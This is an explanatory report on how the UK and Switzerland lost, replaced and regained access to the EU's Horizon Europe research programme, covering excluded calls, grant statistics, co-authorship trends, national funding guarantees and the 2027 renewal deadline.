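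The UK and the EU have since begun to undo this. The Commission's list of July 2026 provisionally treats the UK as associated to the fund, starting with money from the 2026 budget. The European Innovation Council (EIC) now accepts applications from British companies, but will invest in them only if the agreement is amended. The Austrian Parliament's file *Draft Decision No 2/2026 of the Specialised Committee* (2026) has included a draft amendment on the EIC's new Scaleup Fund since May. The UK started with a narrower deal, paid less for it, and is widening it now that relations are better.

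### Calls that the EU can close

An associated country can still be shut out of some calls. Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe law lets the EU limit a call to its own members, or to its members and other countries it names, to protect its "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The Commission writes the limit into the text of the call, so an associated country finds out which calls exclude it after it has agreed to pay.

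The first serious dispute was over quantum technology. In 2021 the Commission proposed keeping the UK, Israel and Switzerland out of applied quantum and space projects because the projects were important to security. All three countries had been in the previous programme and had strong scientists in these fields. When the UK agreed to rejoin in 2023, the EU promised to assess its access to strategic parts of the programme on equal terms with other associated countries, but kept the power to refuse it.

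British access has since improved. The UK gave the Commission assurances about its safeguards, and the Commission accepted them and let British teams into restricted topics for 2025 and 2026–27. By June 2026, Narayan said, the EU had lifted "the vast majority" of the exclusions on sensitive technology.

Some defence funding is still closed to companies from certain countries outside the EU. In July 2026 the European Innovation Council (2026) offered up to €30 million each to companies working on drones, missile defence and similar technology. It accepted companies from the EU, Ukraine and the associated countries in the European Economic Area, namely Norway and Iceland. British, Swiss and Canadian companies could not apply.

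British teams can enter both the 2026 call on trustworthy AI systems and the 2027 calls that include AI for cybersecurity. But Article 22(5) would easily cover a project testing whether a frontier model can help someone hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues found that these tests are also the hardest for rivals to share. A country that joined mainly to study dangerous AI abilities would be relying on the part of the programme where its rights are weakest.

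If the EU shuts British teams out of a call, the trade agreement allows an adjustment to the UK's contribution, and Protocol I then leaves that call's grants out of the correction. The UK can get some financial compensation, but its researchers still lose the project and the contacts that come with it.

A late decision that a country is eligible can do some of the same damage as a refusal. At the joint committee, the UK complained that under the Article 22(5) assessment, applicants learn late in the process whether they are eligible. Suppose a professor in Munich is building a team for a restricted quantum call and can choose between a partner in Bristol and one in Delft. If the EU has not yet ruled on British eligibility, the partner in Delft is safer, and the professor may well choose them even if the EU later rules in Britain's favour. The statistics would then include no application from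 the Bristol team, and the UK would get no adjustment for the lost place.

The UK raised a related problem with joint undertakings, which are partnerships between the programme and industry. Some require participants to belong to a second EU programme, such as the investment scheme InvestEU, which the UK has not joined. British officials fear there will be more such requirements after 2027.

Under Article 22(5), the EU can also turn away an organisation that is based in an eligible country but controlled from an ineligible one. This could matter a great deal in AI, because American companies own several of the leading laboratories in Europe. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. If a restricted call left out the United States, the Commission could refuse Google DeepMind and still admit a British university.

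## What happened to UK and Swiss research outside the programme?

The EU kept the UK out of Horizon Europe for its first three years, 2021 to 2023, and Switzerland out for four. By 2023 British researchers' share of the programme's grants was little more than a third of their 2015 share under its predecessor, but most of that fall came before 2021. The number of papers EU scientists write with British colleagues has changed much less.

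### How each country ended up outside

British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016, and the UK left on 31 January 2020. Its researchers kept full access to Horizon 2020 until that programme ended in December. The UK-EU trade agreement reached at the end of 2020 provided for the UK to join Horizon Europe. Galsworthy described the relief among British scientists in *Partnerships, not posturing, are needed to restore Britain’s place in global science*.

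The relief didn't last, because the UK and the EU fell out over Northern Ireland, as Peden recounts in *It’s a relief we’ve rejoined Horizon*. The Commission held up British membership during the dispute. The two sides announced a settlement, the Windsor Framework, in February 2023 and agreed the research terms that September. The UK rejoined on 1 January 2024, after what Physics Today's *Researchers applaud UK's reentry to European framework program* calls nearly three years of limbo.

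In the meantime British teams could join consortia, the multi-country teams behind most Pillar II projects, but could not lead them. They had to bring their own money, which the British government supplied through its guarantee. Science|Business reported that UK researchers had no access to the European Research Council (ERC), while the British government lists only one small ERC scheme as closed. These accounts probably differ because researchers at British universities could still enter the main competitions and win, but could not take the EU's money unless they moved abroad. Offord's *EU Cancels Funding for UK Researchers in Ongoing Brexit Fallout* reports that the ERC approved 150 grants for applicants at British institutions in one year, then cancelled 115 of them when the UK missed a June deadline for settling the dispute. Most of those winners stayed in the UK and gave up the EU grant.

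Switzerland has lost full membership of the EU's research programme twice. In February 2014 Swiss voters narrowly backed limits on immigration, and their government declined to sign an agreement giving Croatians access to the Swiss labour market. The EU suspended talks on Horizon 2020. In September it let the Swiss back into part of the programme, mainly grants for individual researchers, and it restored full membership in 2017 after Switzerland had accepted the Croatian agreement. In May 2021 the Swiss government ended talks on a broader treaty with the EU, and the Commission kept Switzerland out of Horizon Europe until the end of 2024.

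| | UK, 2021–2023 | Switzerland, 2014–2016 | Switzerland, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Dispute over Northern Ireland | Vote to limit immigration | End of talks on a broader treaty |
| Status | Outside the whole programme | Outside until September 2014, then a partial member | Outside the whole programme |
| Return | January 2024 | Full membership in January 2017 | January 2025 |

In each case, the EU used access to the programme as leverage in a wider dispute that was not about research, and scientists on both sides had no way to settle it.

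### What the UK lost in grants

The best figures are in the UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024*, published in June 2026. It uses the Commission's records to calculate the share of the money in each year's calls that went to British organisations. It excludes grants that the EU awards without competition and the 18 topics, out of 1,163 in 2023 and 2024, that the EU had closed to British teams.

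The statisticians used a different method for 2021 to 2023, because the EU was not paying British winners. They counted every British bid that the EU's evaluators had approved, at the amount the applicants had asked for. The count includes some bids that never became projects and leaves out some that the EU later promoted from its reserve lists. The government warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, so the size of the jump between 2023 and 2024 is uncertain.

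| UK share (per cent) | Highest year | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 as a percentage of the highest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 16.0 (2015) | 5.8 | 9.3 | 58 |
| Pillar I, mostly individual researchers | 21.2 (2014) | 11.0 | 14.3 | 67 |
| Pillar II, mostly consortia | 13.4 (2015) | 3.7 | 6.2 | 46 |
| Pillar III, innovation | 16.2 (2015) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 31 |
| Digital, industry and space (within Pillar II) | 11.9 (2015) | 1.7 | 4.6 | 39 |
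| Bids with at least one British applicant | 33.2 (2016) | 19.0 | 24.1 | 73 |

British teams won €994 million from the 2024 calls, which returned the UK to roughly its 2018 or 2019 level, when its share was already well below the peak. The digital, industry and space part of Pillar II, which includes most of the programme's collaborative work on AI, had one of the steepest falls. By 2023 British organisations were winning less than 2% of the funding there. The figures already exclude topics closed to the UK, so those closures don't explain this.

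Early counts can badly understate a recovery. At the start of 2025, Science|Business put the UK's winnings for 2024 at about €300 million, less than a third of the later figure, because the Commission takes months to choose winners and sign grants. The September 2023 announcement of the UK's return also came too late for some researchers to apply.

### Two figures for the same year

Universities UK published its analysis a month before the government's and reported a much bigger rebound in Pillar I, from 8 per cent in 2023 to 14 per cent in 2024. The government's figures rise from 11.0 to 14.3 per cent. The 2024 figures are nearly the same, so the difference is in how 2023, the last year outside the programme, was counted.

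Universities UK's *Annexe 1* (2026) used records of the money that UKRI, the national research funding agency, had awarded under the guarantee, instead of the EU's list of approved bids. UKRI had not yet uploaded £300 million of those awards. The analysis also excluded every call that covered more than one year, and where a project's year was missing, it spread the money across the three years in the same proportions as the rest.

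The missing £300 million probably accounts for much of the gap, though neither organisation has reconciled the two figures. It comes to about £100 million a year, which equals roughly one percentage point of the whole programme at 2024 levels. If most of the missing awards were in Pillar I, which is much smaller, they would amount to several points there. The government's 11.0 per cent may be slightly high because it includes approved bids that fell through. The true figure is probably between the two and closer to the government's, which would mean Pillar I recovered by about three or four points, not six.

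The two sources also disagree on Pillar III, where Universities UK found a small rise in 2024 and the government found a small fall. They treat the EU's innovation schemes differently, and the safest reading is that little changed.

### Why individual grants came back first

An ERC applicant needs a host university, but no foreign partner has to take a risk on the applicant's country. Once the EU restored British eligibility, researchers in the UK could apply on the same terms as those in the EU. In 2024, researchers in the UK won more of the ERC's grants for established scientists than those in any other country, according to Universities UK. Science|Business' *Following a post-Brexit hiatus, UK researchers now lead MSCA and ERC funding* reports that by 2025 the UK ranked first for Marie Skłodowska-Curie funding and second for ERC grants.

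Research consortia take a long time to build. A coordinator picks partners months before the deadline, often from people they have worked with before. Universities UK describes a project led from Imperial College London that won €23.8 million to develop a blood test for quickly identifying the cause of an illness. The project had 29 partners and built on almost 20 years of collaboration across three successive EU programmes. A team that misses three years of such work also misses the contacts that lead to later projects.

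Leading projects is the hardest part to recover. British organisations coordinated 12.4 per cent of Pillar II projects in 2015 and 5.6 per cent in 2024, after three years in which they could not coordinate any. In 2024, 43 per cent of Pillar II proposals still had at least one British applicant. But that figure includes proposals with only one British partner among fifteen, and that partner may have a small budget and little say over the research.

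Some old partnerships survived. The national supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh had worked with a German centre for more than 20 years when the two won €10 million in 2025 to help British organisations use AI.

Pillar II's share grew by about two-thirds in 2024 relative to its 2023 level, while Pillar I's grew by less than a third. Pillar I is usually said to have recovered fastest, and its share did rise by more percentage points (3.3 against 2.5). But Pillar II finished 2024 above its level at the end of Horizon 2020, while Pillar I had only returned to about its own earlier level. Pillar II's consortia look weak mainly because their share had fallen much further before 2021.

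### Do Europeans still write papers with British scientists?

Grants are only a means to joint research, so another test is whether scientists in different countries still publish together. The evidence on this is more reassuring.

*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) covers papers from nine of the 14 current EU countries that were members before 2004. Neither the share of papers with a British co-author nor the intensity of collaboration changed substantially between 2018 and 2024 in any of six fields, including computer science.

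Intensity here means how often two countries publish together compared with what chance would produce, given how much each publishes:

Intensity = (joint papers ÷ all papers from country X) ÷ (country Y's other papers ÷ all papers without X)

Suppose a database has 6,000 papers. Researchers in country X wrote 1,000 of them and researchers in country Y wrote 600, including 100 written jointly with X. Y is then on 10 per cent of X's papers and 10 per cent of the other 5,000, so the intensity, which is the first share divided by the second, is 1. If the joint papers rose to 150 and the totals stayed the same, the intensity would be 15 per cent divided by 9 per cent, or about 1.7.

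The result for the nine countries is weaker than it sounds because the yearly values are predictions from a statistical model that assumes a straight-line trend from 2010 to 2024. The model could not show a three-year fall in joint papers followed by a recovery.

*Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners* (Hladchenko, 2026) provides a better test and also gives the actual yearly values from Scopus, a large database of journal articles. For most of the 14 countries, collaboration with the UK was strongest in 2023 and 2024. This makes a large drop during the UK's absence unlikely.

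The averages do hide a shift in the kind of collaboration. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (Hladchenko, 2026) analyses papers with authors from two countries separately from those with authors from three or more. Between 2016 and 2024, the intensity of EU members' two-country collaboration with the UK declined. The intensity of their collaboration with the UK in larger groups rose for the older members and fell for the 13 that joined from 2004 onwards. Hladchenko produced all three studies with similar methods, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

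Yusuf Oldac and Francisco Olivos reached a gloomier conclusion from about 85,000 papers published between 2010 and 2022. Nature's *Brexit tore apart European science* reports their finding that papers with EU co-authors fell from 60 per cent of British output in 2015 to 52 per cent in 2022. Their paper, *Reconfiguring UK research collaborations in the post-Brexit era*, reports that East Asia's share of British co-authored papers meanwhile rose from 12 to 17 per cent.

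Both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. Hladchenko measures how often EU scientists work with British ones, while Oldac and Olivos measure what share of British collaboration is with the EU. If British researchers wrote 100 international papers, 60 with EU partners, and later wrote 120, 62 with EU partners, the EU share would fall from 60 to 52 per cent even though the number of papers with EU partners had risen.

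Oldac and Olivos also found that British researchers were less often the first author on papers with EU partners, which usually means they led the work less often. Hladchenko's measures don't capture this because they count a paper the same whoever led it. The fall in first authorship is consistent with the drop in British-led consortia, but it began before the EU barred the UK from leading them.

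### Why the papers held up

Hladchenko suggests that joint publishing stayed stable because the UK continued to take part in EU programmes. That can't be the whole explanation, since the UK was outside Horizon Europe for three of the years in question, and its return in January 2024 came too late to affect many papers published that year.

Older grants are a better explanation. British researchers won £6.8 billion through nearly 11,000 Horizon 2020 projects, according to UKTN's *UK research backed by Horizon has 'bigger impact'* (2025). Many projects run for three to five years, and their papers often appear after they end, so much of the joint work published between 2021 and 2024 probably began before the UK was shut out. If so, the damage should appear in papers from the second half of the 2020s, even though the UK has rejoined.

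The British funding guarantee also kept researchers working together, though it could not make British applicants project leaders. In every year from 2018 to 2024, including the three when the UK was outside the programme, at least a third of Pillar II proposals had a British applicant.

Most research never depended on the programme. The Centre for European Reform's *Can UK science and technology recover from Brexit?* estimates that British science departments received £166 million less in 2020/21 than they would have if EU funding had followed its earlier trend. That was 2.5 per cent of total funding for academic science. A loss of that size could badly hurt particular laboratories without visibly changing the national count of joint papers.

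The last possibility is that scientists who know each other keep working together anyway. Russia is a harsher test of this, because in 2022 the Commission suspended Russian public bodies from its research programmes and stopped paying them. In Hladchenko's Scopus study, the intensity of collaboration with Russia fell from 0.85 in 2021 to 0.63 in 2024 for the older EU members, and from 2.03 to 1.29 for the newer ones. The older members still worked more intensively with Russia than with the United States, for which the figure was 0.53. Hladchenko thinks personal networks may have kept some of the work going.

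The Russian figures suggest that a sharp break can show up in publications within about two years, despite publishing delays, so the stability of British collaboration is probably at least partly real. The comparison is rough because Russia lost EU money but also faced sanctions, and many European universities cut official ties with Russian institutions.

The study of nine countries links the suspension to a fall in Russian participation in physics papers written by teams from three or more countries. The share of these papers with a Russian co-author fell from 16.9 per cent in 2021 to 14.8 per cent in 2024. But in the same model the share was 24.3 per cent in 2010, and a straight line between the 2010 and 2024 figures passes almost exactly through the 2021 figure. The share was already falling before the suspension, and the model can't show whether the suspension made the decline steeper.

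The Swiss evidence is similar to the British. Two-country collaboration between Switzerland and the older EU members peaked between 2022 and 2024, while Switzerland was outside the programme. Swiss organisations were also the seventh most common partners of British teams in projects from the 2024 calls. Switzerland's ties were probably harder to break than most, because it was paying for its researchers to take part and it shares borders and languages with Germany, France, Italy and Austria.

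### How much of the damage came from exclusion?

The UK's share of all grants fell by 10.2 percentage points between 2015 and 2023. About two-thirds of that fall came by the end of 2020, while British researchers still had full rights. In Pillar II, at least 7.2 points of the 9.7-point fall came by then. The UK's share fell no faster during its three years outside the programme than in the five years before.

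The earlier decline came mostly from fewer teams applying. The UK submitted more proposals than any other country in 2014 and was fifth by 2020, yet its success rate held up, according to Chemistry World's *Brexit led to decline in UK participation in EU research programmes*. In 2022, when the UK was outside the programme, the success rate of bids with a British applicant reached 19.6 per cent, the highest in the whole period. The evaluators don't seem to have marked British bids down, but some coordinators were wary of British partners because nobody could predict their future status.

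The largest estimates of lost money don't measure the effect of exclusion. Chemistry World's *UK share of Horizon 2020 funds dropped £1.5bn since Brexit vote* reports a campaign group's estimate of £1.5 billion. That estimate covers Horizon 2020, for which the UK was eligible throughout, and assumes that British researchers would otherwise have kept winning funds at their pre-vote rate. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as other countries improved.

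The best evidence that formal status matters is that the share of bids with a British applicant, which had fallen gradually for years, jumped from 19.0 to 24.1 per cent in 2024, when the UK regained that status. The statisticians measured this share the same way throughout, unlike the funding share, so a change of method can't explain the jump. Other things improved at the same time, including relations between the two governments, and this is only one year of data. Still, researchers responded to membership much faster than they would have if the only problems had been lost contacts or weaker science.

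Some of the harm cannot be counted, because no database records when a coordinator decides not to invite a partner. Universities told Universities UK that established European partners had left them out of bids because of the uncertainty. These are the recollections of institutions that want the UK to stay in the programme, but the complaint is plausible.

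## How can a country keep joint research going while it is outside?

While Britain and Switzerland were outside Horizon Europe, their governments replaced most of the lost funding. The largest stopgap was the British government's guarantee that it would pay for British partners. Coordinators in the EU still hesitated over these partners. Neither government could give its researchers the right to lead European projects, and some partners stopped relying on them.

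### How the British guarantee worked

The British government announced the guarantee on 29 November 2021, eleven months into the programme. It depended on the Commission judging British bids as if the UK had already joined, although the Commission would not sign grants with the winners.

UKRI's *Horizon Europe Guarantee Guidance for Grants Administered via the Innovation Funding Service* (2026) sets out the steps for, say, a university in Leeds with a €500,000 share of a consortium's project. The university applied to the EU as a "beneficiary", the normal status for applicants, and the EU's reviewers scored the bid. If the bid won, the university changed its status to "associated partner", which meant it did its part of the work without signing the EU grant agreement. It then sent UKRI proof of the win. UKRI checked the organisation but not the science, and paid the full share in pounds,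 in quarterly instalments after the university had spent the money. At the rate UKRI set for new applications in 2023, €500,000 came to about £423,000.

Associated partner status made extra work for the rest of the consortium. The British university had no contract with the EU, so the other members were responsible for its part of the project and had to copy some of the EU's grant rules into their own agreement with it. A coordinator choosing between similar teams in Leeds and Lyon therefore had a practical reason to pick Lyon, even without political worries. One small advantage was that a consortium could spend the EU money meant for its British partner on extra work, provided the total stayed within the limit for the award.

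Only an organisation that signs the EU grant agreement can coordinate a project, so a British team could not lead one even with UKRI funding. In 2022 Carsten Welsch, a physicist at the University of Liverpool, won €2.6 million to lead a doctoral training network, and learned a few weeks later that a British university could neither receive the money nor run the project. Allen reports in *Delay joining the €95bn Horizon Europe programme puts UK science in limbo* that Liverpool handed the coordination to INFN, Italy's nuclear physics institute. Welsch also lost the chance to recruit and supervise the network's PhD students in other countries.

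Nineteen of the ERC winners who had to choose that year between their British university and their EU grant moved abroad. The guarantee offered the same money to those who stayed, and under UKRI's *UK association to Horizon Europe and the UK Horizon Europe guarantee* (2023) they could call their projects "selected by the ERC, funded by UKRI" and use the ERC's logo. But they could not switch to EU money after the UK rejoined, and they still can't apply for the ERC's Proof of Concept grants, follow-on funding open only to people whose original grant the ERC pays directly.

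By 1 April 2026 UKRI had issued 4,386 grants under the guarantee, worth £2.2 billion. ERC winners received 12 per cent of the grants and 37 per cent of the money. Their grants averaged about £1.5 million, compared with roughly £410,000 for a typical place in a collaborative project.

Association would have cost far more than the guarantee. *Global Science for Global Good*, a 2023 prospectus from DSIT, the British science ministry, put the cost of seven years at around £14.6 billion, so three years would have cost more than £6 billion. The government did not spend all of the difference on research. In April 2023 a minister confirmed to Parliament that unspent money from the EU programmes budget had gone back to the Treasury the previous year, according to Parallel Parliament. The guarantee cost less partly because it paid only for winning bids, and British teams were winning less funding.

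### A promise renewed every few months

The UK government extended its guarantee in short steps rather than covering every call until the UK joined. The March 2022 extension covered grants due for signature by the end of that year, and in September the government switched to covering calls that closed in 2022, as Times Higher Education's *UK extends Horizon Europe guarantee as EU dispute continues* (2022) reported. That December BEIS (2022), then the ministry in charge of research, added calls closing by 31 March 2023. The UK government's *Horizon Europe Guarantee scheme extension to support UK R&D* (2023) added three more months, and UKRO's *Horizon Europe Guarantee Extension Announced and UKRI Guidance Updated* reports a further three, to the end of September. The guarantee covered all the remaining 2023 calls only after the UK reached a deal with the EU that month.

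The short extensions did harm because coordinators pick their partners early. In early March 2023, British funding was certain only for calls closing by June, so a coordinator planning a bid for a September call couldn't know whether it would cover a British partner. Every extension came through, so the partner would have got the money. But it is much easier to leave a partner out at the start than to replace one later.

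Members of Universities UK said uncertainty was the main reason they took less part in the programme between 2021 and 2023, although funding was available throughout. One said the guarantee was not enough to convince its own staff or its EU partners. Carla Molteni, a physicist at King's College London, told Allen in 2022 that applications were falling because a bid took a lot of work and its outcome was uncertain.

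Ministers probably kept the steps short because they expected a deal soon. In July 2022 they came close to an open-ended promise. BEIS's *Supporting UK R&D and collaborative research beyond European programmes* (2022) committed the government to fund successful bids to any call that had closed before talks failed, if they did fail. UKRI would also assess individual applications if the EU stopped reviewing them. This closed most of the gaps in principle, but it depended on a "point of non-association" that had no date.

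A longer promise would have cost little extra, since the government paid for those years anyway. It might have weakened Britain's negotiating position by suggesting that the country could tolerate exclusion, though the EU was also losing British partners.

### How Switzerland paid first and got back in early

Swiss researchers started from a worse position. From June 2021 they could not enter the main competitions for individual grants, according to the SNSF's *Horizon Europe once again open to Swiss researchers*. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Implementation of the Swiss transitional measures for Horizon Europe* reports that about a third of the programme was closed to them. The rest was open if Switzerland paid.

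The government therefore needed two kinds of measure, which SERI, the federal research office, describes in its *Financial overview*. In the open part, SERI paid Swiss members of consortia directly, much as UKRI did. In the closed part, national bodies ran replacement competitions, and Switzerland put extra money into some programmes of the European Space Agency, which is not an EU body.

SERI budgeted CHF 2.6 billion for the calls of 2021 to 2024, with CHF 1.8 billion for direct funding and CHF 0.8 billion for the closed parts. A country outside the programme pays for each project until the project ends, so SERI expects to make payments until at least 2034.

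The Swiss money was also limited. In June 2025 the government found another CHF 75 million for direct funding, subject to parliament's approval. Euresearch's *Federal Council Releases Further Funds for Direct Funding 2021–2024* reports that officials still expected requests to exceed the funds, so they ranked pending and future requests by priority. A Swiss team could therefore win a place in an EU project and still have to wait for its funding.

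Swiss researchers moved from national to EU funding in stages. In March 2024 the EU let them enter that year's ERC competition for established scientists, although the Swiss government still had to pay the winners. That July the EU opened three of the ERC's 2025 competitions to them because the talks had gone well, according to Euresearch's *Access for Researchers in Switzerland to the first 3 ERC Calls 2025*. Almost all calls opened to them on 1 January 2025, more than ten months before the two sides signed their agreement.

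The Swiss federal government backed this arrangement with a guarantee. It would have funded the 2025 winners itself if negotiators had not initialled the agreement by the time grants were due to be signed, according to the University of Geneva's staff guidance, *Swiss participation in the Horizon package 2021–2027*. Negotiators initialled it in April 2025. SERI's *Status update Horizon package* (2025) says the agreement could apply provisionally from signature, but will not fully enter into force until Switzerland and the EU ratify a much wider package.

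Early eligibility is the best stopgap because it lets researchers compete for grants again, which no national government can arrange alone. But the EU decides when to offer it, so a country in a serious dispute can't count on it. In the Swiss case, the EU opened more calls as the talks advanced. British applicants had a form of early eligibility from 2021, but had grants cancelled when the talks stalled.

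### Pioneer, the replacement that Britain never used

In April 2023 the British government published its plan for a domestic programme, called Pioneer, in case talks with the EU failed. It would have spent the whole £14.6 billion set aside for association, including what the guarantee had already cost.

| Part of Pioneer | Budget to 2027/28 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Up to £2 billion | Fellowships, professorships and PhD places |
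| Innovation | Up to £3.5 billion | Large projects with business, including "moonshots" |
| Global | Up to £3.8 billion | Work with partners in and beyond Europe |
| Infrastructure | Up to £1.7 billion | Laboratories and equipment |

Pioneer's most attractive offer was to individual researchers, who could have received fellowships of up to ten years, worth between £2 million and £10 million, with less paperwork than the EU's. It would also have funded British teams to join large Horizon Europe projects as outsiders, without EU funding or the right to lead. Around two thirds of calls allowed this. The government promised this money only for grants signed by March 2025.

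DSIT argued that Pioneer would give British scientists over £3 billion more than association would. It reasoned that under association the UK would pay the EU more than its researchers won back, whereas all of Pioneer's money would stay in Britain. DSIT called the figure illustrative because it had assumed that British teams would win their average from 2014 to 2020, and those winnings had varied by 40 per cent between years.

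The calculation also leaves out the partners that come with an EU project. Ten fellowships in Britain might produce excellent science without involving any researchers in the EU.

Pioneer's funding was also less secure than the EU's seven-year budget, because all four parts depended on future British spending reviews. The government that designed Pioneer lost an election fifteen months after publishing the plan.

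The Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior science advisers, told the prime minister in June 2023 that it preferred association to Horizon Europe. Its *Association to Horizon Europe and Pioneer* (2023) argues that the exchange of ideas in Horizon Europe would be "impossible to replicate" and that Pioneer would take time to build. CaSE, a British group that campaigns for research funding, doubted in *Pioneer* (2023) that a new scheme could soon match the ERC's prestige, and pointed out that nobody had said who would run several parts of it.

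There is less evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. Cancer Research UK, a charity that funds much of the country's cancer research, polled 84 cancer researchers that summer. Three quarters wanted association and 11 per cent preferred a British scheme, The Independent reported. In 2026, 89 per cent of the members that Universities UK surveyed disagreed that a long-term British fund would be better than Horizon Europe. The cancer poll was small and covered one field, and the universities had been winning EU grants again for two years when surveyed. Still, both margins are wide, and the universities were asked about a long-term fund, so their answer can't just reflect fear that Pioneer would be short-lived.

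The UK's return ended the plan before it started. Some university leaders then asked ministers to keep the decade-long fellowships, according to Times Higher Education's *Horizon association deal ‘opens door for Pioneer reappraisal’* (2023). That was reasonable, since an associated country can still pay for longer fellowships at home.

### Small grants and organisations outside the EU

Two countries can also give their researchers small grants to start working together and prepare bids for larger funding. The UK and France did this in 2024 with a "pump-priming" scheme, which DSIT funded and Universities UK ran. Its four priority areas were AI, hydrogen and energy, space, and quantum technology.

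In 2025 Coventry University and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy agency, won one of these grants, €2 million from the EU, to study how hydrogen equipment releases PFAS, the long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals". The CEA leads the project, which also includes two manufacturers, ITM Power and Intelligent Energy.

Universities UK chose this example to show that its own scheme works, and one success is no guide to how many other pairs won nothing. The scheme also began after the UK had rejoined, so it is better evidence about rebuilding joint research than about keeping it going while a country is outside. A pair who prepared a bid in 2022 would have faced the same bar on British leadership and doubts about British money. Even so, these grants are cheap and need no agreement with the EU, so a government could offer them from the first day outside.

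Some European research bodies never required EU membership or association. COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) pays for networks of researchers to meet, train and visit one another, but not for the research itself. The UK stayed a full member throughout, and its researchers could receive COST money on the usual terms, so UKRI left COST out of the guarantee. EU politics can still affect COST, because most of its budget comes from the framework programme.

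Eureka, a network of governments that supports joint projects led by companies, doesn't have that weakness. Each government generally pays its own participants, and DSIT planned to put some of Pioneer's innovation money through the network. Eureka suits a company developing a product better than a university group studying a basic question. Neither body runs anything comparable to the ERC.

| Stopgap | Cost | Speed | Prestige | Can researchers lead? | Partners kept |
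|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK guarantee | £2.2 billion in grants by April 2026 | Eleven months after the programme began | EU selection, but a British grant | Not EU consortia | Many existing ones, though some coordinators stopped inviting British teams |
| Swiss direct funding | CHF 1.8 billion | Covered calls from 2021 | EU selection, but Swiss money | Not EU consortia | Those in open calls |
| Swiss replacement competitions | CHF 0.8 billion | First calls in 2021 | National | Yes, at home | Few by design |
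| Early EU eligibility | The normal contribution, or national payment until the agreement is ready | When the EU agrees | Full | Yes, once the agreement applies | Most |
| Pioneer (never launched) | £14.6 billion planned, including the guarantee | Published 27 months into the programme | Unproven | Yes, at home | Some, as outsiders in EU projects |
| Pump-priming grants | Small | Possible at once | Little | Yes, within the pair | One or two at a time |
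| COST and Eureka | Existing membership | No gap | Modest | Yes, in their own networks | Existing networks |

### Was money really the easy part?

Both governments replaced grants far more easily than leadership, reputation or the confidence of partners. Julian Downward, who runs a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said in August 2023 that British science was regularly losing its best junior faculty to EU countries, where they could take up ERC grants (Smith, 2023, *Cancer research scientists urge UK government to reach a deal on Horizon*). The guarantee offered them the same money to stay, but they wanted the grant itself or doubted that Britain would remain a good place to do research.

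Other evidence suggests that British funding alone worked quite well. Of the 134 ERC winners in 2022 who either moved or lost their grants, only about one in seven moved. This suggests that most of them valued staying where they were more than the ERC's prestige. They may still have preferred the ERC grant to the British one, since moving a family and a laboratory is hard.

UKRI's international champion said in September 2024 that money from the guarantee had helped academics stay competitive for the UK's return. Times Higher Education's *UK researchers ‘back in the game’ for Horizon Europe funding* (2024) reports that the same official thought businesses were proving harder to bring back. UKRI ran the guarantee and had an interest in its success, but the quick recovery in ERC grants supports the official's claim about individual researchers.

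The UK lost the right to lead projects because of a rule about who may sign an EU grant, and regained it as soon as the agreements applied. Persuading partners to accept a British coordinator again took longer.

Funding also had gaps, as the Swiss queue showed, and one affected British researchers even after the UK had rejoined. The Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the health industry, funded four topics in one of its calls from EU budgets that predated the UK's return. British teams couldn't request EU money for these topics, and the guarantee excluded them because it covered only teams that had requested it. The government said it had hoped to pay but could find no workable way. A separate British research programme stepped in for one of the four topics, on cell therapy for type 1 diabetes.

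## What are the ways back in?

A government can fund its researchers while the country is outside Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but only the EU can readmit the country. The EU readmitted Britain after the two sides settled their dispute over Northern Ireland, and readmitted Switzerland while still negotiating a much wider deal with it. Both countries will need new terms when Horizon Europe ends in December 2027, and the EU has not yet agreed the budget or rules for its successor.

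### What unlocked each return

Britain could return only after the Windsor Framework of February 2023 changed the rules for moving goods between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Offering money for research would not have been enough on its own.

After the Windsor Framework, the UK and the EU took until September to agree on research, mainly because of money. The UK did not want to pay for the years its researchers had missed, or to overpay while they recovered. It ended up paying no contribution for 2021 to 2023, and the EU accepted the correction mechanism for years when UK researchers won little funding. Britain was outside for 36 months, 26 of them because of the dispute over Northern Ireland and ten because of the bargaining and formalities that followed.

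The EU reopened its research calls to Swiss researchers in stages as talks with Switzerland on a new package of agreements advanced. The talks opened in March 2024 and negotiators settled the substance of the package that December, but the two sides did not sign the research agreement until November 2025.

The package covers far more than science, including the free movement of people, electricity, food safety and regular Swiss payments to poorer EU countries. The research agreement consists of a general agreement of unlimited duration, which sets out how Switzerland takes part in EU programmes, and a separate protocol with the terms for each programme. When Horizon Europe ends, the two sides will need only a new protocol. The UK has something similar, since the rules on EU programmes in its trade agreement will outlast its Horizon Europe protocol. This saves months of legal drafting, but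 the EU does not have to offer either country a new protocol.

The Swiss package still has to pass a vote before it can be ratified, and Swiss researchers have already lost their place once because of the 2014 vote on immigration. If voters reject the new package, the EU will have to decide whether to penalise Swiss researchers a third time.

The Swiss order is better for a government in a hurry, because researchers can compete for grants again while diplomats finish the agreement. If talks stall, though, the EU may cancel those grants, as it did to British winners in 2022.

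### The deadline at the end of 2027

The EU excluded Switzerland in 2014 and both Switzerland and the UK in 2021, each time at the start of a seven-year programme. It did not remove either country partway through an association. The UK stayed in Horizon 2020 through four years of bitter Brexit talks, and Switzerland kept its full membership from 2017 until that programme ended. A dispute does the most damage when an agreement has run out and the EU can decline to sign the next one. This will next happen in January 2028, to every associated country at once.

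The EU cannot conclude associations until it has adopted the programme's law, and the law has to follow the budget. Last time, EU leaders agreed the seven-year budget in July 2020, the law followed in April 2021, and the first associations, with Norway and Iceland, were in place by October 2021. If leaders agree the next budget in December 2026 and the remaining steps again take 15 months, the first associations will take effect around March 2028, three months into the programme.

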